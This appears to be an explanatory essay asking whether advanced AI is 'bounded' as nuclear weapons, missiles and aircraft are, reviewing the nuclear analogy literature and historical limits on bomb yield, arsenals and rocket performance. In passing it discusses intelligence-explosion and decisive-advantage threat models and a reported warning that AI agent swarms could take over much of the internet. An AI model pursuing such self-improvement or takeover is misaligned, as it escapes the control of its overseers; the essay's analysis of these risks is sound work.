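# Is advanced AI bounded in the way nuclear and conventional weapons are?

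## What is the claim, and what does "bounded" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems perform tasks people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, translating, programming or planning. Since 2023 public figures have often compared the most capable of these systems with nuclear weapons. That year hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes the comparisons that followed. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said AI posed a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI,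 suggested a counterpart to the American agency that regulates nuclear power plants.

These comparisons stress similarities between AI and weapons. Some writers instead stress a difference, arguing that bombs, missiles, aircraft and drones all eventually run into physical limits and AI does not.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the contrast runs as follows.

1. Physical constraints limit weapons. Matter, energy and money decide how powerful, how fast and how numerous they can be.
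2. Intelligence multiplies every other capability. Better thinking produces better weapons, and also better medicine, logistics, persuasion and science.
3. Intelligence can improve itself. A system that is good enough at AI research can build its own successor, which can build the next.
4. So AI has no limit comparable to those that hold weapons back.

In informal discussion, people reduce the argument to a phrase, calling AI an "unbounded vector" or intelligence a "multiplier that scales itself". The writers who come closest to the full argument mostly defend parts of it.

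The idea that intelligence can improve itself goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, restates Good's thesis that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, until the result vastly exceeded human intelligence. This thesis does not imply that intelligence would grow without limit, and Yudkowsky leaves open how large the increase would be. He takes the key issue to be returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains when it uses the intelligence it has to improve itself.

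The usual evidence that intelligence acts as a multiplier is the record of human research. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a century's advances, including assault rifles, jet aircraft, stealth technology and the atomic bomb as well as penicillin, transistors and synthetic fertiliser. Research contributed to all of them, so more research ability should produce more advances of every kind on the list. But the list cannot show how much of each advance came from thought and how much from laboratories, factories and test ranges. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applies the idea to strategy. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across mental work, to give "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes him as an example of a genre it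 treats sceptically.

People more often assume that advanced AI is unbounded than say so. *The Power of Intelligence*, an online essay, observes that people tend to assume that a superintelligence's power will be "practically unbounded". The essay's own definition of superintelligence includes a limit, since it allows arbitrarily high cognitive ability and computing power but keeps the system subject to the laws of physics. The assumption requires only "ample headroom" above human ability. Others, who regard AI as a normal technology, call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", according to oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which disputes their view.

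### Who rejects the comparison on other grounds

Much of the published criticism of the nuclear analogy has little to do with physical limits. A September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay on the trouble with the analogy grants that both technologies are powerful, hard to control and useful for good and harm, and that a race for either could shift the balance of power. Its objections, in Minval Politika's translation, concern governance. Inspectors can track nuclear material far better than the components of AI. States built the bomb and still control it tightly, whereas private companies build AI for profit, faster than governments can regulate it. Nuclear technology has a fairly narrow range of uses, while AI is spreading into almost every sector. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian account of the same essay, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models.

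The essay also doubts that the nuclear order succeeded as well as its admirers think, and this part of its argument does touch on limits. President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 states would have the bomb within a decade, but nine have it now. The essay attributes much of this difference to superpower pressure and expense. Sweden and Switzerland dropped their programmes because of the cost, while India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea paid it and built the weapon.

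Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks that analysts have neglected three parts of the analogy: command and control, safety, and the habit of calling AI development a new Manhattan Project, after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. She finds the comparison of command useful up to a point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies likewise make decisions that could eventually harm millions. But the harm happens differently, because an AI model does its damage after its release, when people misuse it at scale. She quotes the *Foreign Affairs* essay, which says that nuclear weapons offer no parallel to the public release of a "generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". In that passage, only the word "improvable" comes close to the argument about limits, and it means that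 others can improve a released model, not that the improvement has no end.

In their June 2025 AI Frontiers article, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Kahn and Horowitz call policy built on the nuclear analogy conceptually flawed, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, like electricity. They would rather regulate AI sector by sector. *Today's AI Threat*, a paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects to the picture of sudden catastrophe. It likens the danger to nuclear winter, the slow and indirect aftermath of a nuclear war, and warns that equating AI with the blast itself revives the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

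Garrison Moratto's *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence* (27 September 2026), also circulated as *Infinite Friction* (2026) on Watts Up With That?, sounds closest to the argument about limits. Moratto denies that powerful AI will lead to "a geopolitical plateau of strategic stability" through a static balance of power, negotiated as in the nuclear age, and argues that only control "of the continuum" would bring one. This plateau is a settled relation between states. Rivalry can stay unsettled after a technology has stopped improving, so Moratto's thesis, even if correct, would not show that AI has no ceiling.

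Daalder, however, keeps the analogy. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, he argues that governments should control AI as they control nuclear technology. He cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has written that the strongest AI systems may be starting to resemble weaponizable nuclear material.

The widest survey of this literature is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), in which the political scientist Sophia Hatz sorts 43 works into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The critics she cites name several differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect; companies and other non-state actors do much of the research; experts disagree about the risks; and development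 is fast and uncertain. The last point bears on limits, but only in terms of speed and predictability. None of the critics she lists objects that weapons have an upper limit and AI has none.

Hatz still defends the analogy. Her main finding is that writers use it for purposes that need little similarity between AI and nuclear weapons. They use it to describe strategic problems, to warn of failures such as the Baruch Plan (the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control), and to make radical proposals discussable. She argues that we can also learn from a policy that worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of reading nuclear history, but it doesn't help with the four-step argument, which depends on one particular difference being real.

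### Models, training and compute

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights by training rather than by hand. In training, the program makes predictions on a huge body of text or other data, measures its error, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats until more passes aren't worth the expense. Running the model means using the finished weights on new inputs. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

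Training and running an AI model both take compute, the amount of calculation. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Compute comes from specialised chips, which need factories to make them and electricity and cooling to run. Developers can also find methods that get more capability from the same compute, a gain called software efficiency.

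Training a frontier model is a large expense that its developer pays once. Copying the weights afterwards costs almost nothing, which is why Digi24's point about copying matters. A company can duplicate its model in minutes, whereas a state needs more enriched uranium or plutonium for each new bomb. But running the copies uses compute every time, so the company can run only as many at once as its chips can support.

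### Four kinds of bound

"Bounded" can mean at least four things, and the argument sounds stronger than it is when they run together.

A bound on performance is a level that no version of the technology can exceed, however much anyone spends on it. For example, water in an open pan at sea level will not get hotter than about 100 degrees Celsius, and a bigger flame only makes it boil away faster.

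Scarce inputs limit a technology differently. A bakery could bake any number of loaves with enough flour, but it stops when the flour runs out. Its loaves have not reached a limit of quality, and baking could resume with more flour. Investment, trade or a cheaper substitute can therefore shift a bound on inputs.

A technology's usefulness may also be bounded. The technology can keep improving past saturation, the point after which more of a capability adds little to what its owner can achieve. Once a reading lamp is bright enough for the page, making it ten times brighter doesn't help anyone read better. The saturation point depends on the purpose, and the brighter lamp would be useful in an operating theatre.

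The fourth kind limits the rate of improvement. A beginner at the piano can hire five teachers and still will not learn in a month what usually takes five years, because hands and memory take time to change. This does not limit how well the pupil will eventually play. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* reproduces a researcher's list of factors that might set the pace at which intelligence amplifies itself, including investment, software complexity and the gathering of empirical information. Gathering information takes time because even a system that can think of a thousand experiments has to wait for their results.

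A technology can be bounded in one of these senses but not in another, and the answer can also depend on what its owner wants. Chess programs, for example, have beaten the best human players for about two decades and have kept getting stronger. Perfect play sets a limit on their performance, but inputs hardly constrain them because they run on ordinary chips. Their usefulness saturated long ago for an owner who only wants to beat people, but not for one who wants to beat other programs.

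### Three shapes of growth

Disputes about the rate of improvement are usually about the shape of the growth curve. In exponential growth, a quantity *x* grows at a rate proportional to its current level, *dx/dt = kx*, where *k* is constant. People often call this "accelerating" because the yearly gain gets larger, even though each doubling takes the same time.

Growth that levels off has a ceiling *L*. One common form is *dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L)*. When *x* is far below *L*, the term in brackets is close to one and the curve looks exponential. As *x* approaches *L*, that term shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

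Growth that accelerates in the strict sense follows *dx/dt = kx^(1+a)*, with *a* greater than zero, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before it, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within five years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so some limit must end this pattern before then, but the formula doesn't determine at what level.

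The table uses assumed numbers for illustration. Each curve starts at 1 and doubles or very nearly doubles in the first year. The second column has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Levelling off | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 17 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 148 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | formula breaks down |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | – |

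For the first three years, the first two columns are so close that ordinary measurement error would hide the gap. By the tenth year, one is about eleven times the other. A run of steady doublings is therefore weak evidence about whether a ceiling exists. Acceleration would show up sooner, but it would not rule out a ceiling either. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round takes less time than the last, at least for a while.

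### Where the argument changes its meaning

Given these distinctions, the four steps connect less well, because they are about different things. The claim about weapons concerns performance (how much energy a bomb can release) and inputs (how much material a state can obtain). The claim that intelligence multiplies other capabilities concerns usefulness, and the claim about self-improvement concerns rate. The conclusion is that AI is unbounded in general, although none of the steps addresses AI's own performance or inputs. A system that improved itself at an accelerating pace could still reach a ceiling, and would reach it sooner.

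The effect of a multiplier depends on what is already there. *AI and Cheap Weapons* separates weapons whose cost is mainly expertise from weapons whose cost is mainly material. An effective biological weapon requires a lot of knowledge about growing, storing and dispersing an agent, but the laboratory is comparatively cheap, so an AI system that supplies the knowledge removes most of the obstacle. Even if expertise were free, building a nuclear weapon would still require uranium enrichment and large-scale industry. The same increase in intelligence would therefore make much less difference to nuclear weapons than to biological ones.

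Some policy proposals assume that AI is bounded, contrary to the argument's conclusion. Hatz describes plans that treat advanced chips like fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb requires. One is "Chips for Peace", a framework under which member states would restrict other countries' access to essential inputs. Such a plan can work only if AI is bounded by its inputs and rivals cannot easily get around that bound. Anyone who supports the plan while calling AI unbounded must mean that it is unbounded in some other sense.

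In a more careful version of the argument, AI has limits, but the limits on its performance and inputs lie well above the level at which it would give one side a decisive advantage, its usefulness does not level off before then, and it could reach that level faster than rivals or governments could respond. This version is compatible with every physical limit on computing and is still alarming, but it can be wrong in more ways. It fails if chips and electricity run short too early, if extra intelligence stops helping because physical work sets the pace, or if AI research yields smaller gains for each further round of effort.

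## What has limited nuclear weapons?

The argument's first step, that physical constraints limit weapons, holds for the atomic bombs of 1945, but it fails in its most obvious sense for the hydrogen bomb, because physics sets no upper limit on the size of the explosion. Nuclear weapons still stopped getting bigger in the early 1960s, for reasons that had more to do with aircraft, geometry and the number of Soviet cities than with the energy a bomb can release.

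A nuclear weapon's yield is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton is a million. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

### Why a fission bomb has a ceiling

A fission bomb splits heavy atoms, usually uranium-235 or plutonium-239. When a neutron splits one of these nuclei, it releases energy and more neutrons, which can split others. This chain reaction grows only if enough material sits close together, because in a small piece too many neutrons escape through the surface. Physicists call the amount needed the critical mass.

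Large fission bombs are hard to build because the designer must keep the material from reaching critical mass before the intended moment, and this gets harder as the quantity grows. Once the reaction starts, its heat blows the material apart, usually before most of it has reacted. The historian Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *Kilotons per kilogram* that only about 1.3 per cent of the 64 kilograms of uranium in the Hiroshima bomb split. The designers of the Nagasaki bomb used explosives to squeeze 6.2 kilograms of plutonium, and about 15 per cent of it split. But the explosives weighed some 2,400 kilograms, and the finished bomb was slightly heavier than the Hiroshima one. In practice, pure fission bombs have stayed below a megaton.

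### The bomb without a limit

A hydrogen bomb gets round this ceiling by joining light nuclei as well as splitting heavy ones. Fusion fuel such as deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, has no critical mass. No amount of it will start fusing until something heats and compresses it, so a designer can keep adding more. In the design that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out in 1951, a fission bomb heats and compresses a separate capsule of fuel. That capsule's explosion can then set off a larger capsule.

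Before anyone had a working design for a hydrogen bomb, American scientists recognized that its explosive power had no inherent limit. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to develop the bomb, then called the "Super". The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised against it. Its members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once the problem of ignition was solved, they wrote, there would be "no limit to the explosive power of the bomb itself" beyond what delivery imposed, because deuterium was cheap and the energy would rise in proportion to the amount used. They saw no technical limit on the damage if the bomb were carried by ship or submarine. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wrote in a separate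 minority opinion that "no limits exist to the destructiveness of this weapon".

Eminent physicists once called the bomb unbounded, and they were right about yield. The first test of the new design, in November 1952, released 10 megatons. A test in March 1954 released 15, a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Four months later, Teller told the committee about two designs under way at his laboratory in Livermore, California. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) recounts that the first, Gnomon, would yield 1,000 megatons and set off the second, Sundial, which would yield 10,000. Some members were "shocked", and one objected that it would contaminate the Earth. Rabi suspected an "advertising stunt", but Livermore worked on Gnomon for several more years and planned to test a prototype in 1956, though the test never happened.

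Teller's Sundial proposal looks less eccentric given how fast bomb yields were growing. Between August 1945 and March 1954, the largest yield doubled about every ten months. At that pace, it would have reached 15,000 megatons in late 1962, close to what Teller proposed.

The largest nuclear test took place on 30 October 1961, when a Soviet bomber dropped a 50-megaton weapon, later named the Tsar Bomba, over Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. Its designers had planned for 100 megatons, but the physicist Andrei Sakharov had the uranium-238 in its final stage replaced with lead, which halved the yield and removed most of the fallout. Leonid Feoktistov, from a rival Soviet laboratory, saw in the design only "an increase in weight and size". Its builders denied that it was so simple. Neither side thought 50 megatons was the physical limit, but no state has tested a larger bomb since.

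### What a bomb weighs

Nuclear fuel can release only a limited amount of energy per kilogram. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 would release about 17 kilotons, and complete fusion of a kilogram of lithium deuteride, the usual fusion fuel, would release about 50 kilotons. Real weapons yield far less per kilogram because they fly apart before all the fuel reacts and they carry casings, explosives and other parts that release no nuclear energy.

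Theodore Taylor, an American weapon designer whom Wellerstein quotes, wrote in 1987 that pure fission warheads had reached yields of at most about 0.1 kilotons per kilogram. Strategic thermonuclear warheads had reached about 6, which he thought was probably close to the practical limit.

| Weapon or fuel | Yield | Weight | Kilotons per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNT | – | – | 0.000001 |
| Hiroshima bomb, 1945 | 15 kilotons | 4,400 kg | 0.003 |
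| Nagasaki bomb, 1945 | 20 kilotons | 4,700 kg | 0.004 |
| W76, a US submarine warhead | 100 kilotons | 164 kg | 0.6 |
| Soviet bomb of 1961, full design | 100 megatons | 27,000 kg | 3.7 |
| Taylor's practical limit | – | – | about 6 |
| Complete fission of uranium-235 | – | – | 17 |
| Complete fusion of lithium deuteride | – | – | 50 |

Taylor's figure describes what designers had achieved, and some of them expected to do better. In 1961 American officials estimated that they could build a 100-megaton bomb weighing about 13,600 kilograms, or more than 7 kilotons per kilogram. After the tests of 1962 they thought that 50 megatons might fit into 4,500 kilograms, or 11 kilotons per kilogram, though the bomb might be too wide to be practical. Nobody built either weapon. The bound on performance therefore lies between the 6 kilotons per kilogram that designers reached and the 50 that physics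 allows, and the evidence doesn't narrow the range further.

Even by the optimistic estimates, Sundial would have been far too heavy for any aircraft to lift. It would have weighed about 1,700 tonnes at 6 kilotons per kilogram, and about 900 tonnes at 11. In 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the largest bomb that would fit inside a B-52, the main American heavy bomber, would be roughly 16 tonnes and nearly eight metres long, with a yield of 50 megatons. Missiles carry much less. The advisers of 1949 had foreseen this limit on delivery and the way around it. Wellerstein mentions speculation that a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo, which needs no aircraft, might carry a very large warhead.

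### Blast and the cube-root law

Weight alone would not have made large bombs unattractive if the damage had grown in step with the yield, but blast damage grows more slowly. Peak pressure at a distance *R* from an explosion of yield *W* varies roughly as *W/R³*, the relation behind the comparison of buried and surface explosions in Physics Today's *Nuclear Bunker Busters, Mini-Nukes, and the US Nuclear Stockpile*. If a certain pressure is enough to wreck a building, the distance at which a bomb produces that pressure grows as the cube root of the yield:

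*R ∝ W^(1/3)*, so the area destroyed *∝ R² ∝ W^(2/3)*.

Much of a larger weapon's extra energy goes into the sky, because the blast fills a volume of air while buildings stand on a surface.

The area destroyed by a nuclear blast grows as the two-thirds power of the yield. A 100-kiloton warhead has a tenth of the yield of a one-megaton warhead but destroys about 0.215 (0.1^(2/3)) of the area. Ten 100-kiloton warheads therefore destroy about 2.15 times as much area as one megaton warhead, with the same total energy, provided that their circles of damage do not overlap. The record 50-megaton explosion of 1961 had about 3,300 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but the area exposed to a given blast pressure was only about 220 (3,300^(2/3)) times as large.

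In 1949, the majority of the General Advisory Committee described the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, as having 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb and 20 to 100 times its area of damage, which fits the rule that damage area grows as the two-thirds power of energy. The members also described its yield as unlimited. Yet, assuming the aircraft of the next few years, they could not tell whether it would be cheaper or more expensive than ordinary fission bombs in damage area per dollar.

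Popular accounts sometimes overstate how slowly bomb damage grows with yield. Wellerstein writes that a 100-megaton bomb is only a little more than twice as damaging as a 10-megaton bomb, but that is the ratio of the distances at which they cause medium blast damage, 33 and 15 kilometres. The damaged area is about 4.6 times as large. The burned area grows faster, almost in proportion to the yield in clear air, because heat spreads over the surface of an expanding sphere. Fire therefore made very large bombs more effective than the blast figures suggest, up to a point. At gigaton yields the explosion in effect blows a hole in the atmosphere, and the ordinary scaling rules break down. A 1963 study estimated that 10,000 megatons exploded 45 kilometres up could start fires across a circle 800 kilometres wide, about the size of France.

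### Smaller warheads and better aim

Large bombs usually get more yield from each kilogram, so the cube-root law does not by itself explain why the nuclear powers chose smaller warheads. For example, an aircraft that can carry 4,200 kilograms could carry one 25-megaton bomb at Taylor's limit, with about 8.5 times the blast area of a one-megaton weapon. It could instead carry 25 W76 warheads, with a combined blast area about 5.4 times that of the one-megaton weapon. The large bomb covers more area, but any of its blast that extends past a city's suburbs falls on farmland. The smaller warheads can be sent to 25 different places, which matters because cities are scattered.

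Better accuracy also favoured smaller warheads. Doubling a warhead's yield extends its radius of damage by about 26 per cent. Landing about a fifth closer to a hardened target, such as a missile silo, has the same effect and adds no weight. As guidance improved, designers could reduce yield and still destroy the target. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Design of a modern thermonuclear weapon* puts a typical modern warhead at 200 to 300 kilograms and several hundred kilotons. That is about one kilogram per kiloton, compared with 300 in 1945, but well short of Taylor's record. Designers had stopped pursuing the highest yield for a given weight because their employers had other priorities.

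US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara defended this choice before the Senate in 1963, according to Time's *Defense*. He said that a very large bomb exploded at 100,000 feet or above could cause fires over hundreds of square miles, but that dividing the attack among several bombs would cause even more destruction.

McNamara's department was less certain in private. In March 1963 he had formally asked for the highest yield that a B-52 could carry, according to Wellerstein. Defense officials continued to believe that very large bombs were "significantly superior" against deep bunkers. Their view was reasonable, since a bomb has to shake or crush a bunker through a great depth of rock. A scientist at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, wrote in early 1962 that the military would like a few such bombs "even though no known targets justify such weapons".

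Politics and self-interest also limited yields. The Air Force considered a 1,000-megaton weapon in 1959 and judged that it "might be feasible but not desirable", partly because lethal fallout might not stay inside the enemy's borders. A 1963 treaty banned atmospheric tests. Weapons with such large yields could not be tested underground instead, because a 50-megaton fireball has a radius of about three miles and the deepest mine is only two and a half miles deep.

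In the later 1960s, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recommended putting several independently aimed warheads on the Poseidon submarine missile and on 400 of the 1,000 land-based Minuteman missiles. Warheads small enough to share a missile became the core of the American arsenal.

### How much damage was enough

McNamara's staff also tried to calculate the point at which further warheads would achieve little. They aimed for "assured destruction", the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after a Soviet surprise attack. Their standard was killing 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. Alain Enthoven, who ran the office that did the calculations, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith later published the results, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises.

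One hundred delivered warheads, each equivalent to a megaton, would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 per cent of the population and destroy 72 per cent of industry, so the second hundred would add only 13 percentage points of industrial destruction. Beyond two hundred, the added damage would fall sharply relative to the expense.

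Nuclear arsenals saturate because the number of large targets is limited. Leitenberg (2026) explains that big cities and their infrastructure cannot move, so the set of targets stays roughly constant and, without active defences, the number of weapons needed is not hard to calculate. A planner sends the first warheads to the biggest cities and later ones to progressively smaller places, so later warheads add less destruction.

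These numbers come from models, however, since no one has fought such a war. "Little" is also relative, because going from 15 to 21 per cent of the population means roughly 15 million more deaths. The results also depended on how analysts defined industry. McNamara explained in the Defense Department's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), a memorandum to the President, that his staff had replaced an index that gave weight to war industries with a plain measure of industrial output. War industries were concentrated in a few places, so a small attack appeared to destroy a larger share of industry under the old index. Censors deleted the damage figures from the released memorandum but left his conclusion that, past a certain number of warheads, further ones "do not appreciably change the results".

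McNamara gave different figures again in public. In *Mutual Deterrence*, he said that 400 weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The other calculation had 200 weapons destroying a larger share of industry. He may have been stating a cautious minimum. All these estimates give a curve of the same shape, but with the bend in different places.

The 20 to 25 per cent standard had no physical basis either. Enthoven and Smith called it a judgment that the Secretary of Defense reached and that the President, Congress and apparently the public accepted. A government that wanted to destroy every Soviet missile silo would have needed a different number.

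### Arsenals larger than the calculation required

If a few hundred delivered megatons were enough, the United States had built far more than it needed. According to Wellerstein, its stockpile peaked at about 20,000 megatons in 1960 and stayed above 5,000 until the early 1990s. He put it at around 2,000 in 2021. The number of warheads worldwide kept rising until 1986, long after American megatonnage had started to fall, and has dropped a long way since.

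Part of the excess arose because the calculation counted only warheads that reached their targets, and a country that expects to absorb a first attack must own many more than it plans to deliver. McNamara estimated in 1965 that more than half of the American forces would survive even if the Soviet Union aimed all its available missiles at them. The alert forces alone carried over 2,200 weapons, though he considered 400 sufficient. Planners also had to cover military targets, which grew in number as the other side built more launchers.

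The bound on usefulness therefore removed the reason to want more destruction of cities, but governments found other reasons to keep building weapons. We can infer little about when a technology's owners will stop building it from saturation in one of its uses.

### Fissile material

The scarce input was weapons-usable uranium or plutonium. Hydrogen bombs need it too, because each uses a fission bomb to start the fusion reaction, and modern warheads usually contain both plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, so a state must either separate out the rare uranium-235 in large plants or make plutonium in reactors.

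In the first part of its 1949 report, the General Advisory Committee said it was not satisfied with American production of fissile material. It asked for studies of low-grade ores, more separation plants and more reactors, and said that officials should not reject projects merely because they were expensive. Reactor neutrons could make either plutonium or tritium, the form of hydrogen that the committee expected to need for igniting the Super, so making more of one meant making less of the other. Deuterium, the fuel that made yields unlimited, was cheap and was never the bottleneck.

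Spending greatly eased the limit set by scarce fissile material, and by 1960 the United States had tens of thousands of weapons. The limit held much more firmly for smaller states, and expense helped to end the Swedish and Swiss programmes. The shortage has therefore done more to limit how many countries have the bomb than how many bombs a rich country can build.

### Tests, and a runaway that could not start

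Bomb designers relied on tests to improve their weapons. The 1949 committee saw no experiment "short of actual test" that would do much to show whether a design for the Super worked. When the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, warhead design slowed until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. A hydrogen bomb does not help design the next one, except through the measurements scientists take when it explodes, whereas AI systems can already write code for AI research.

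In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project feared that an atomic explosion might get hot enough to start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air, with each heated layer of the atmosphere igniting the next. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others compared how fast the reactions could release energy with how fast the atmosphere could dissipate it. They found that dissipation was faster, so a reaction in the air would cool and die out. The first atomic test went ahead in July 1945.

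Fusion dies out in open air but sustains itself in the compressed fuel of a hydrogen bomb, where energy builds up faster than it escapes. Whether a process runs away depends on the balance between gain and loss, which has to be worked out for each case because intuition can't settle it.

Homeland Security News Wire draws a lesson for AI from this episode. In September 2026 Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. The article accepts that such claims deserve serious investigation, but argues for the discipline the bomb scientists showed, with capability, likelihood and consequence assessed separately. That is a fair standard of conduct, but the method is harder to apply to AI. Bethe and his colleagues could calculate from the known behaviour of nuclei and radiation. For AI that improves itself, the corresponding calculation would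 weigh the progress from each round of research against the growing difficulty of the next, and no established theory gives values for either.

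## What has limited missiles, aircraft and drones?

A hydrogen bomb has no upper limit on its energy, but missiles, aircraft and drones have limits on speed and range, each described by a short equation. They have to carry their own fuel or batteries, and carrying more makes them heavier. The claim that physics holds weapons back is strongest for these machines. Yet they have kept getting more dangerous, mostly because there are more of them and they hit their targets more often.

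### Missiles and the rocket equation

A rocket moves by throwing exhaust backwards. When it throws out a small mass of propellant *dM* at speed *v*, conservation of momentum gives it a small gain in speed, *du = −v dM/M*, where *M* is its remaining mass. The same kilogram of propellant therefore adds more speed to a nearly empty rocket than to a full one. Adding up these gains from launch until the propellant runs out gives the formula that NASA's *Ideal Rocket Equation* derives:

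*Δu = v ln(full mass / empty mass)*, or *full mass / empty mass = e^(Δu/v)*.

Speed sits in the exponent, so each equal step in speed multiplies the mass of the rocket. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, the figures are:

| Speed gain (km/s) | Full mass ÷ empty mass | Share of launch mass left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.2 | 31% |
| 7 | 10 | 9.7% |
| 10.5 | 33 | 3.0% |
| 14 | 106 | 0.9% |

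Faster exhaust would help, but the chemical energy of the propellants limits its speed. *Worked Examples*, from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, assumes about 3.2 km/s for a typical rocket. Hydrogen engines passed 4 km/s in the 1960s, and chemical engines have gained little since.

The mass left after the burn also has to include the tanks and engines. If these weigh 6 per cent of a fully fuelled rocket, as in the Embry-Riddle example, a rocket with 3 km/s exhaust can gain at most about 8.4 km/s, even with no payload. Designers get past this limit by stacking stages and dropping each one when it is empty. The rocket then doesn't have to accelerate empty tanks and engines, but the stages' mass ratios still multiply. Two stages that each gain 7 km/s need a mass ratio of about ten each, or about a hundred together.

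Payload is a small part of an intercontinental ballistic missile's (ICBM's) launch weight. Russia's newest ICBM, the Sarmat, weighs over 200 tonnes at launch and carries about 10 tonnes, or about 5 per cent, according to Al Jazeera's *سارمات "الشيطان".. لماذا أطلقت روسيا أقوى صاروخ نووي في التاريخ؟* (2026). A rocket that accelerated the same 10 tonnes to 14 km/s would weigh more than 1,000 tonnes, even if its tanks and engines weighed nothing.

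The Sarmat will replace the SS-18, a Soviet missile whose current version entered service in 1988. *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* (Liang, 2026) reports that both carry up to ten warheads. Physics only partly explains why the load hasn't grown. According to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the SS-18 has room for 14 warheads, but Russia declared ten under an arms treaty and probably fills the other places with decoys.

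After a test on 12 May 2026, President Putin said that the Sarmat could fly more than 35,000 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart by the shortest route, so range beyond that only gives a missile a choice of direction. It could approach the United States over the South Pole, for example, while American warning systems have mostly watched the north. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the very long range matters more for public relations than for operations.

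Building even a missile with familiar performance has proved hard. Russia first scheduled the Sarmat for 2018. It flew successfully in April 2022, but Liang counts at least three failures between then and the success of May 2026. *Russia moves troubled Sarmat nuclear missile toward deployment despite repeated test failures* (Murdoch, November 2026) reports an International Institute for Strategic Studies analysis of satellite images, which suggests that Russia may be preparing the missile for duty, although doubts about its reliability remain.

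### Why the flight still takes half an hour

Flight times between continents have hardly changed since the first ICBMs because gravity largely determines them. Once its engines stop, a ballistic missile coasts along an arc through space, and its speed at that point determines how far it goes. Without air resistance or the Earth's rotation, a missile would need a speed of at least about 6.8 km/s to travel 8,000 kilometres, and at that speed the flight would take 28 minutes. For 10,000 kilometres the figures are 7.2 km/s and 32 minutes. SciTechDaily puts the top speed of existing ICBMs at about 6.4 km/s, slightly below both of these speeds.

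A faster missile launched at the same angle would overshoot, so it can arrive sooner only by flying a lower, flatter path. This also has a limit, because an object moving sideways at about 7.9 km/s just above the ground would circle the Earth instead of landing. At that speed, 10,000 kilometres takes 21 minutes. Engineers could therefore cut about ten minutes from the flight on that route, unless the missile kept firing its engines to hold itself down, which the rocket equation shows would take a great deal of propellant.

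Several countries are developing boost-glide missiles, which ride a rocket to high speed and then glide through the upper atmosphere. They can manoeuvre, but the air slows them down. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated one based on the HTV-2, an American test vehicle. A glider that started at 6 km/s lost half its speed over 6,000 kilometres, because producing lift also creates drag. Over intercontinental distances it was slower than a similar ballistic missile on a low path.

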